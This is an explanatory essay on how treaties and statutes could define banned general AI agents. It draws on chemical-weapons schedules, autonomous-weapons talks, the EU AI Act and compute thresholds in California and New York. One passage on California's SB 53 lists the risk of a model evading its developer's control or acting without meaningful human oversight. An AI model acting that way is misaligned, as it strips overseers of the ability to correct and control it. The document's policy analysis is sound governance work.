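# Defining prohibited autonomous general AI in treaties and statutes

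## What a legal ban on general AI agents has to define

A ban on general AI agents would prohibit building AI software that can take on almost any task and pursue it for days with little human direction. Most proposals would leave other AI legal, such as programs that predict protein shapes or balance the load on a power grid. The ban, whether a national statute or an international treaty, depends on how it defines the prohibited software, and drafters have few existing definitions to copy. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI in major treaties, statutes or regulations.

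One reason to exempt some systems from a ban is that they are useful. Another is that some researchers hope bounded AI, with a mathematical proof that it meets a safety requirement, could supply both economic benefits and a defence against more dangerous AI. But proving things about software is slow and rules out designs that nobody knows how to verify, so a rival who skips the proofs can build something more general and sell it sooner. As long as unverified general agents stay legal, developers who verify their systems may lose the market, or an arms race, before those systems protect anybody. Legally restricting unverified general agents could relieve that pressure, but only if a developer, a judge and perhaps a foreign inspector can tell which systems the restriction covers.

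### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the non-profit Future of Life Institute launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition whose political demand drafters have since tried to turn into law. More than 70,000 people have signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and the political broadcaster Steve Bannon.

The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports going ahead. An introductory paragraph above the demand defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

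That wording is enough for a petition, but a drafter would still have to settle which tasks count as cognitive, how large a margin is significant, how many exceptions "essentially all" permits, and who decides that scientists have reached a consensus. Even the campaign's own wording varies. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes it as "vastly more capable than humans". A system that beat everybody at 60% of cognitive tasks would meet the press release's definition but fall well short of the Statement's.

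A change in wording can make a definition describe a very different milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These forecasts are out of date, and full automation also requires firms to deploy the machines, but the two similar-sounding milestones were still 69 years apart in the same survey.

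By September 2026, bills in both the United States and the United Kingdom sought to ban superintelligent AI, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

### Models, systems and agents

"AI" can refer to several different objects, and a legal definition has to specify which one it covers. One is the model, a trained network made up of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a particular architecture. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters as the model processes data, so that its outputs improve. Developers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. The total used to produce a model is its training compute.

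Total FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which runs at 312 trillion FLOP per second and so performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. Running constantly at full speed, 100,000 of those chips would take about half a year to complete a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP.

Post-training is further training of an existing model. It includes fine-tuning on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted based on its score for each attempt. Post-training can take little compute relative to the improvement it yields. Heim and Koessler (2024) say fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the original training compute, and cite estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as multiplying its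 training compute by 5 to 20 would. A different firm from the one that built the model can do the post-training, because anyone can download and alter the parameters of an open-weight model.

Inference is running the finished model to compute an output from a user's input. Each run also uses compute, but this inference compute does not count towards the training total.

A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. For a ban on agents, the important component is the scaffold, software that gives a model memory, tools such as a web browser, and a loop in which it can act, take in the result and act again. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal in this way, choosing and taking several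 actions with little human direction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), scaffolding lets agents make plans and remember important details with much less human oversight.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) formally defines an agent at time t as a model's parameters, θ_t, and a scaffold, Σ_t, made up of instructions (p_t), memory (m_t), tools (T_t) and control logic (g_t). The agent's behaviour depends on both, so two agents with identical parameters can behave quite differently, and a law that refers only to the parameters cannot distinguish them. In Osmond and Jego's example, a huge, state-of-the-art model that only generates text has no agency, while a smaller, older one running in a loop with permission to write to a database is highly agentic.

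A regulator also cannot safely assume that an agent will act as its underlying model's answers to questions suggest. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) treats that assumption as strong and unsubstantiated, though the evidence against it is preliminary and the question is still open. The problem is harder still when a developer combines several models or agents into a system that can do things none of them can do alone.

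### Six invented test systems

The six systems below are invented, and their numbers are round figures that fall on different sides of the thresholds drafters have set. Testing every definition against the same six makes it easier to see which systems each definition covers and how a developer might evade it.

| System | What it is | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| A, the protein model | Predicts protein structures and takes no actions | 2×10^24 FLOP of training |
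| B, the question-answerer | A general language model with no tools or lasting memory | 5×10^26 FLOP of training |
| C, the tool-using agent | System B in a scaffold with memory and internet access, pursuing goals for a week at a time | No training beyond System B's |
| D, the retrained open model | An open-weight model to which another firm adds reinforcement learning on long tasks | 8×10^24 FLOP of original training, then 2×10^23 FLOP |
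| E, the agent team | 1,000 copies of System D, each given one narrow job and able to message the others | 8,000 chips running at 10^15 FLOP per second each |
| F, the verified grid controller | A narrow power-grid control program with a machine-checked proof, designed by a general planning model in a sealed laboratory | 2×10^26 FLOP to train the planning model |

A ban on general agents would presumably be meant to cover System C and exclude System A. How to treat the other systems is less obvious. System B takes no actions, but adding a scaffold, which is ordinary software, would turn it into System C. In System D, the second firm adds training equal to only 2.5% of the original, but that is the part that teaches the model to keep working at a long task.

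Each copy in System E has only a narrow job, but the chips together can perform 8×10^18 FLOP per second. At that speed, in about 12 days they could perform as many operations as all of System D's training required. System F's proof covers the controller, which leaves open how to treat the general model that designed it.

### Bright lines and standards

A drafter can separate such systems with a bright-line rule or a standard. A bright-line rule uses a test that anyone can check against the facts, such as a number. A standard requires a judgement, for instance about whether a system is "dangerous". *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on how technology laws go wrong, uses an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who compares "Speed Limit 55" with "drive safely". Both are meant to make driving safe. Drivers and police can apply the number in seconds, but it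 prohibits a careful driver from doing 60 on an empty road and allows a reckless one to do 50 in fog.

Lawyers call a definition over-inclusive if it catches harmless cases and under-inclusive if it misses harmful ones. A speed limit is both, and legislatures accept that because arguing about safety at every traffic stop would be worse. A rule to "drive safely" avoids both problems in principle, but nobody can be sure what it covers in a close case until a court has ruled.

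Lawmakers also have to choose what to base the definition on. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argues that they should stop using the term "AI" to define a law's scope, because the existing definitions are vague and include harmless systems like game-playing programs. He recommends naming the source of the risk instead, which might be a technical approach (reinforcement learning), an application (facial recognition) or a capability (acting on the physical world).

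### Five questions for any definition

Schuett's requirements for legal definitions overlap a good deal with the features that Heim and Koessler look for in a regulatory metric. For a ban they come down to five questions:

1. Does the definition catch the dangerous systems?
2. Does it spare the useful ones?
3. Can a developer know in advance which side a project falls on?
4. Can an outsider check?
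5. How easily can people avoid it?

Even for driverless cars, a much simpler case, lawmakers wrote a definition that covered useful machines they had not meant to regulate. In 2011 Nevada passed the first US law on driverless cars, which defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". Commentators soon noticed that this covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that the legislature had to repeal the law and write a more detailed one.

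Developers can know in advance whether a system is banned only if the legal definition uses quantities they can measure or estimate before building it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test capabilities only once the model exists and observe effects on the public only after release. This delay may be tolerable for a disclosure rule, but it is a serious flaw in a ban on development, because a developer could break the law without knowing it and the forbidden system would already exist.

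The 2025 essay *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects to defining the banned AI by its ultimate outcome. If the law forbids whatever leads to human extinction, nobody can establish a breach until there is no one left to enforce it. The essay recommends banning measurable precursors instead, citing nuclear arms control as the model, with its figures of 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. The comparison is a little loose, because no treaty makes those amounts the limit of a ban. International inspectors treat them as roughly enough for a bomb, and can check them by weighing the material.

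Software has fewer physical properties to measure. Bommasani and colleagues note that outsiders may be able to reproduce test results, but that checking training compute may require monitoring the developer's computing resources, and the size of a training dataset may be impossible to observe. They also cite an AI law in New York as a warning against letting companies alone decide whether a law covers them, since many may conclude that it does not.

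States can begin avoiding a treaty's restrictions within a few years of signing it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit" around the Earth. The Soviet Union developed a missile that complied with this wording by entering an orbital path and coming down before it completed a full circuit. American limits on supercomputer exports had a different problem. The government defined a supercomputer by its operations per second and raised the threshold from 195 million in 1991 to 85 billion by the end of 2000. By then, *The Governance Misspecification Problem* explains, buyers could link many ordinary computers, each below the limit, into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. The speed-based limits stayed in force until 2006. System E raises the same problem with AI agents in place of computers.

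How much each question matters depends on the kind of law. In a treaty, the most important question is whether outsiders can check compliance. Each government gives up something that a rival might secretly keep, and it cannot send its own police into the rival's data centres or rely on the rival's courts. If it cannot tell whether the rival is complying, its suspicion gives it a reason to cheat too. Negotiators may therefore accept a cruder measure that misclassifies some systems, if inspectors can verify it.

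Under a criminal statute, prosecutors can seize records and question employees, so the definition can depend on facts that outsiders cannot see. Giving developers clear notice of what is forbidden matters more, because the penalty may be prison. Schuett quotes the US Supreme Court's 1926 objection to laws so vague that people "must necessarily guess at" their meaning, and European Union law has a similar principle of legal certainty. This matters in Britain, where the superintelligence bill would create new criminal offences. Out-Law News, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, lists large fines and imprisonment among the possible penalties.

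## How negotiators defined chemical weapons and autonomous weapons

Governments have already tried to write prohibitions for two technologies that also have lawful uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons, even though civilian factories make some of the same substances in thousands of tonnes. Talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human operator, began in 2014 and have produced a working definition but no treaty.

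### The general purpose criterion

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention's inspections, publishes the definitions in Article II. The article first defines a toxic chemical very broadly, as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its effect on life processes, regardless of its origin or how it was made. On its own, this definition would cover bleach and most cancer drugs.

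Toxic chemicals and their precursors count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty, and the exception applies only if their "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical attack, military uses that do not rely on toxicity, and law enforcement. Police may therefore use tear gas on rioters, but the treaty forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare.

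The words about types and quantities matter because people can lie about what they intend. An inspector can compare a stock with the purpose its owner claims for it. A laboratory that tests gas masks might need a few grams of nerve agent, but ten tonnes would be far more than the tests require.

Article II also defines munitions "specifically designed" to release toxic chemicals as chemical weapons, with or without their contents, so an empty shell built to spread nerve agent counts as one.

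### Phosgene under both parts of the treaty

Phosgene is a gas that attacks the lungs, and armies used it to kill tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War. Manufacturers now use it to make polyurethane foam and polycarbonate plastic. Although phosgene is a toxic chemical, a factory that made 20,000 tonnes a year and turned all of it into ingredients for foam would have no chemical weapons, because the purpose is industrial and the quantity fits the factory's output of foam. If the owner set aside 50 tonnes to fill artillery shells, that portion would become a chemical weapon, even though the molecules are the same.

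The second part of the treaty is a set of three lists, or schedules, that governments and inspectors use to decide which chemicals to monitor. According to OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, a chemical may belong in Schedule 1 if somebody has developed or used it as a weapon, or if its structure closely resembles that of a chemical already listed there. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk and that, under the criteria in OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018), industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for those that industry makes in bulk, including phosgene.

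In Britain, the national authority's guidance, UKNA's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), requires a site to declare in advance if it will make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year. The foam factory would have to make this declaration, and it is large enough that international inspectors could also visit and check whether the amount of phosgene it makes matches the amount it uses.

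The 30-tonne threshold determines only whether production must be declared. A workshop that made 5 tonnes for use in shells would have nothing to declare under that rule but would still be violating the ban. Chlorine is not on any schedule, because the world makes too much of it for inspectors to track, but a cylinder of chlorine dropped on a town is still a chemical weapon.

### Covering agents that nobody had listed

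The general purpose criterion covers chemicals that did not exist when diplomats wrote it, because it depends on what a chemical does to the body and what its owner intends to use it for. The definition of a production facility has a similar catch-all, covering plants that make Schedule 1 chemicals and plants that make any other chemical that can be used for weapons and has no permitted use above 1 tonne a year in that country.

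The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed in secret, tested this arrangement. None was on a schedule in March 2018, when attackers used one to poison the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The agent was still a chemical weapon under Article II, because killing people is not a permitted purpose. But governments did not have to declare stocks of it by name, and the routine inspections for listed chemicals did not cover it.

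In November 2019 the convention's member states agreed to add Novichoks to Schedule 1, adopting one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia. The changes, the first to the schedules since the treaty came into force, took effect in June 2020. A short entry can cover a family of molecules by describing their common structure. The OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024) includes 84 newly added Schedule 1 chemicals.

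Vil Mirzayanov, a Soviet chemist, revealed the Novichok programme in 1992 and published chemical structures in 2008. For more than a decade after that, the convention's lists did not clearly cover Novichok agents, and only its broad ban did.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Negotiators have found autonomous weapons much harder to define. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Informal meetings began in 2014, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts started work in 2017 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In 2023 the member states told the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). This meant the group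 could discuss what an agreement might contain without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

Part of the difficulty was that governments meant different things by autonomy. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) uses nearly the same test. British military doctrine from 2017 set a far higher bar, requiring an autonomous system to understand the intent behind its orders and work out how to achieve it. A Chinese paper submitted to the talks in 2018 listed five features, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started and that it could learn to do things people had not expected.

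These differences determine whether existing weapons count as autonomous. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that the American Patriot missile system, in service since the 1980s, can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. In its automatic mode, a Patriot battery meets the American definition. It doesn't meet the old British definition because it cannot understand human intent, or the Chinese one because its crew can switch it off. A government could therefore support a ban on "autonomous weapons" under the old British or Chinese definition without giving up any weapons it owned.

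Horowitz and Kahn think a yes-or-no definition of autonomous weapons is the wrong aim because weapons differ in how much discretion they have over targets. They add that the public break in 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic was partly about the difference between "fully autonomous weapons", Anthropic's term, and "autonomous weapon systems", the Pentagon's term.

### The working definition of September 2026

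The experts' group revised its definition several times. Comments by the campaign group Article 36 (2024) include the July 2024 draft, and the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contains the December 2025 draft. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a final version, which the legal scholar Aurel Sari analyses in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

| Version | What the weapon consists of | What it can do without an operator's intervention |
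|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | A weapon system | Select and engage a target after activation |
| November 2024 | An "integrated combination" of weapons and other components | Identify and/or select a target, and engage it |
| December 2025 | A "functionally integrated combination" of them | Identify, select and engage a target |
| September 2026 | A combination of them "operating together" | Identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result |

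Small changes of wording altered what the definition covered. According to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, requiring a weapon to "identify" a target as well as select it could narrow the scope, a concern the Chair tried to address with an extra subparagraph. Delegates also argued about the word "lethal". In the United Nations (2026) transcript of the 31 August debate, Panama rejects a proposal to limit the definition to weapons that kill, because the laws of war also protect civilians from injury. South Korea later asks for wording about lethal force in the main sentence. The final version mentions loss of life, but a subparagraph is meant to keep a weapon in scope when someone uses it only to injure people or destroy objects.

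Negotiators also disagreed about how much of the choice of target a human has to make. A missile sent after a particular enemy formation that soldiers have picked out falls outside the definition, but a drone told to attack any tank it finds in a valley falls inside, because the drone selects which tanks to hit. A United Nations transcript shows that the Chair recorded this understanding shortly before the group adopted the text. Ireland had warned that exempting pre-selected targets would create a loophole, since an operator's judgement about a target gets less reliable the longer and farther the weapon travels. Ireland also doubted that a watertight definition existed, and called the search for one before negotiations "futile".

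The Chair also put on record that the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered proposals based on a weapon's design purpose or primary function, but had not adopted them. Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention made the opposite choice. Under the group's definition, a drone that can either ask for permission to fire or fire by itself is covered, even if its owners always use the first setting.

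Sari argues that the phrase "operating together" may cover too much. Under the older phrase, "functionally integrated", a component was part of a weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. A missile battery can fire without data from a military weather station, so the station was not part of the weapon. The Chair considered the two phrases equivalent, but Sari is unconvinced. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a second may confirm it and any of several weapons may attack, and these roles can change from hour to hour. It may then be impossible to say in advance which combination is the weapon, and any sensor that could contribute might count as part of a weapon.

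### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most weapons that meet this definition would stay legal under the leading proposal, often called the two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. The ICRC has recommended since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people, and regulate the rest.

The December 2025 draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cannot be used in compliance with the laws of war, or whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as those laws require. For other autonomous weapons, it called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit the kinds of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without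 human involvement, and be able to deactivate it in time.

A definition can be loose when it only determines which weapons are under discussion. For the harder distinction, between banned and regulated weapons, the draft uses compliance with the laws of war, a standard that already applied to every weapon. A ban on general AI agents would have no comparable body of existing law to rely on, so its definition would have to specify more fully what is banned.

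The September report did not settle whether there would be a treaty. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than 70 states had supported using the group's work as a basis for them. Türkiye joined the consensus but said that the work should not lead to a legally binding instrument and that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

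The decision fell to the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating a rulebook. The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold, who writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes the last night. Under the text on the screen at about two in the morning, states would still negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the first had been changed to "elaborate" and the second had been removed.

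ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to keep talking until 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. All the states in the group had accepted a definition eleven weeks earlier, and ThePrint reported in March that Russia and the United States opposed new binding rules because they considered existing law sufficient, so the definition was not the main reason for this outcome.

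### What carries over to general AI agents

Intended purpose works well for separating chemical weapons from legitimate chemicals because a given tonne of phosgene usually has one use, which its owner has to choose. A general agent has no single purpose. Its developer has the peaceful commercial aim of building an agent that does whatever customers ask, and the customers choose the particular goals later. The same agent might be used to book flights and to break into a bank. An exemption for industrial and research purposes would probably cover every AI company.

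A definition based on purpose would also leave out much of what supporters of a ban worry about. A chemical attack happens only if someone intends it, but a general agent might do great harm while pursuing a goal that its developer and user both considered innocent. In that case, a court would find no prohibited intention.

A definition could instead be based on capability, as the autonomous weapons talks suggest, but this creates other problems. A system's capabilities can be tested only after it is built, which is too late for a ban on building it, and outsiders running the tests would need access to the software, which Türkiye was anxious to protect. The weapons definition also concerns only one kind of act, attacking a target. Horowitz and Kahn note that AI running on a weapon needs narrow, well-bounded functions and that the frontier AI debate is about different problems. A definition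 of general agents has to describe a capacity for almost any task, which no short list of verbs like "identify, select and engage" will cover.

The schedules are difficult to copy for a different reason. Phosgene is the same molecule in every factory, so a chemist can recognise it from a sample. A trained model is a file of numbers, and a little further training changes those numbers but may leave the model's abilities almost as they were. A list of forbidden files would therefore be out of date immediately. Chemists can often guess at a molecule's toxicity from its structure, but no one can yet determine a model's abilities from its parameters. Quantity is also a poor guide, because a person can make a thousand copies of a model in an afternoon.

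Defenders of a broad ban can fairly reply to this second problem that the schedules guide inspections and do not define chemical weapons. Leaving a chemical off the list therefore does not make it legal to use as a weapon, and member states can amend the schedules without rewriting the prohibition. An AI treaty could likewise ban general agents in broad terms and attach a technical list of things that inspectors can find, such as large clusters of chips or very large training runs. A developer who stayed below every threshold on the list would still break the law by building a forbidden agent. A British bill on superintelligence takes roughly this approach, with a broad prohibition and a list of precursors.

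The types-and-quantities test might also work for AI. If a company says it is training a weather model but has booked a hundred times the computing power such models need, an inspector has grounds to doubt the claim, just as they would if a laboratory said it needed ten tonnes of nerve agent to test gas masks.

This reply answers the objection about lists better than the one about purpose. The convention can leave its central prohibition broad because a foam manufacturer knows that it is not making weapons. An AI developer may not know whether its next model will be a forbidden general agent, and it could not find out from a list that exists only to guide inspectors. The list would also have to change much faster than the chemical schedules, which went 22 years without an amendment. If changing it required the agreement of every member state, as decisions in the CCW do, one government could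 block any change.

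## Computing power as the legal line in the EU AI Act and US state laws

The European Union, California and New York already use training compute to decide which AI developers have extra legal duties. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold has to assess risks, report to officials and publish some documents, but none of these laws bans the model for exceeding it. Because companies have to apply these thresholds to real projects, the laws are the best guide to how a compute threshold would work in a ban.

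### The EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The chapter's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that these capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

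Nobody can test a model's capabilities before the model exists, so Article 51(2) adds a threshold for training computation. A model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The law draws this conclusion from the amount of computation alone, unless somebody shows otherwise.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. Recital 112 of the Act, on a page by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that developers know the total compute before training ends because they plan large training runs and reserve the chips in advance.

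When notifying the Commission, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the arguments as too weak, the model keeps its systemic-risk status. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, these arguments must concern the model's capabilities.

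The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. The first few, in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the training compute, which can be inferred from cost, time or energy use. The later ones, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include benchmark results, the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to". The Commission also considers the number of users, and presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model.

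Autonomy and access to tools distinguish an agent from a system that only answers questions, but Annex XIII lists them among many criteria that officials weigh together. A developer could not tell from the annex whether a planned model would qualify.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, given developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this by a delegated act, a rule that it adopts itself and that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the figure was still 10^25.

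The Commission has also been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The European Commission says it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Crossing 10^25 FLOP is lawful, so the Commission can remove a model from the European market only after a company breaches a duty.

A ban could not easily copy the right to rebut the presumption. The developer's evidence has to concern capabilities, and the most convincing evidence comes from testing the finished model. If building the model were the offence, a developer would have to commit the offence to get that evidence. Forecasts from smaller models might help, though a court would have to decide how far to trust them.

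### California and New York at 10^26 operations

The US state laws use a figure ten times higher. They followed Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state bills continued to use the 10^26 figure.

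California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model) trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Including integer operations closes a small gap in the EU wording, since some chips can do part of the training in integer arithmetic.

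The definition of a "frontier developer" also covers somebody who has only started training a model but "intends to use" that much compute, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). This wording would be useful in a ban because it applies before the forbidden model exists. Prosecutors could look for evidence of intent in budgets and chip reservations.

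Most of the law's duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers publish a simpler report on each model. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million.

The law refers to autonomy when it describes harms, but not when it defines which models it covers. Its catastrophic risks include a model evading its developer's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be a crime if a human did it. A developer has to consider these risks only if the model exceeds the computing threshold.

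California also made its threshold harder to change than the EU's. According to the committee's analysis, an earlier version let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered. Legislators removed this power to address opponents' concerns. Instead, the Department of Technology will report annually, starting by 1 January 2027, and can only recommend new definitions. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

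New York's RAISE Act began with somewhat different definitions, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act uses the same 10^26 threshold and takes effect in January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, notes that both states use revenue only to identify large frontier developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) counts three state laws on frontier developers as of June 2026.

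### Estimating training compute

For most language models, anybody who knows the number of parameters and the amount of training data can estimate the compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more, for a total of about six.

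Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.56×10^13), or about 3.8×10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's.

The formula can give a badly wrong estimate if it is applied to the wrong number of parameters. In a "mixture of experts" model, only some of the parameters are active for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is 3.3×10^24 FLOP with the active parameters, well below the EU threshold, but counting all of them would raise it to 6×10^25, well above the threshold.

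The formula is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates many attempts before each adjustment. A developer can instead calculate the total from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the top speed of each chip, the running time and the share of that speed the chips achieve. For example, 16,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, working at 40% of that speed, would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days.

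Either method leaves some uncertainty. The Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers choose their method if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. An error of that size seldom matters for a model at ten times the threshold, but a ban would give developers a reason to stop just below the threshold, where the error could change whether the model is prohibited.

### Why lawmakers use compute

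Lawmakers like compute largely because a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test. Engineers already track it, and an outsider with access to the chips or their records can check it without having to agree with the company about what counts as intelligence.

Using more compute also costs more. If a developer rents the chips in the last example for $2 an hour each, reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost nearly $140 million, while reaching 10^25 would cost about $14 million. These sums leave out staff, data and failed experiments, but they show why a university laboratory or a small start-up is unlikely to cross either threshold by accident. A threshold lets a government ignore thousands of smaller projects without examining each one.

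Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". They advise lawmakers to plan for changing the number, and for replacing the metric itself if it stops working.

### Reaching the same ability with less compute

As training methods improve, developers can build more capable models without crossing a fixed compute threshold. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the pace of improvement using results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a statistical model of how well each one predicted text, given its size, training data and year. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

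If that rate had continued after the EU adopted its threshold in mid-2024, abilities that then took 10^25 FLOP to train would take about 7×10^23 FLOP by December 2026. A ban set at 10^25 FLOP would by now allow models far more capable than its drafters had in mind.

The average rate may overstate what small developers gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained small models with and without the main inventions of the period, and could account for only a small part of the estimated improvement. Much of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with compute. Developers working far below a threshold would therefore benefit less from new methods than those above it.

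The price of using AI has fallen even faster. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) found that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering a question from a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. Cheaper chips and price competition also contribute to this decline, so it doesn't measure training compute. The falling price matters for a ban mainly because it lets people run a permitted model for much longer, or run many more copies.

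More developers are crossing the thresholds. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, the first being OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023. Such counts are estimates because the leading companies rarely publish their training compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26.

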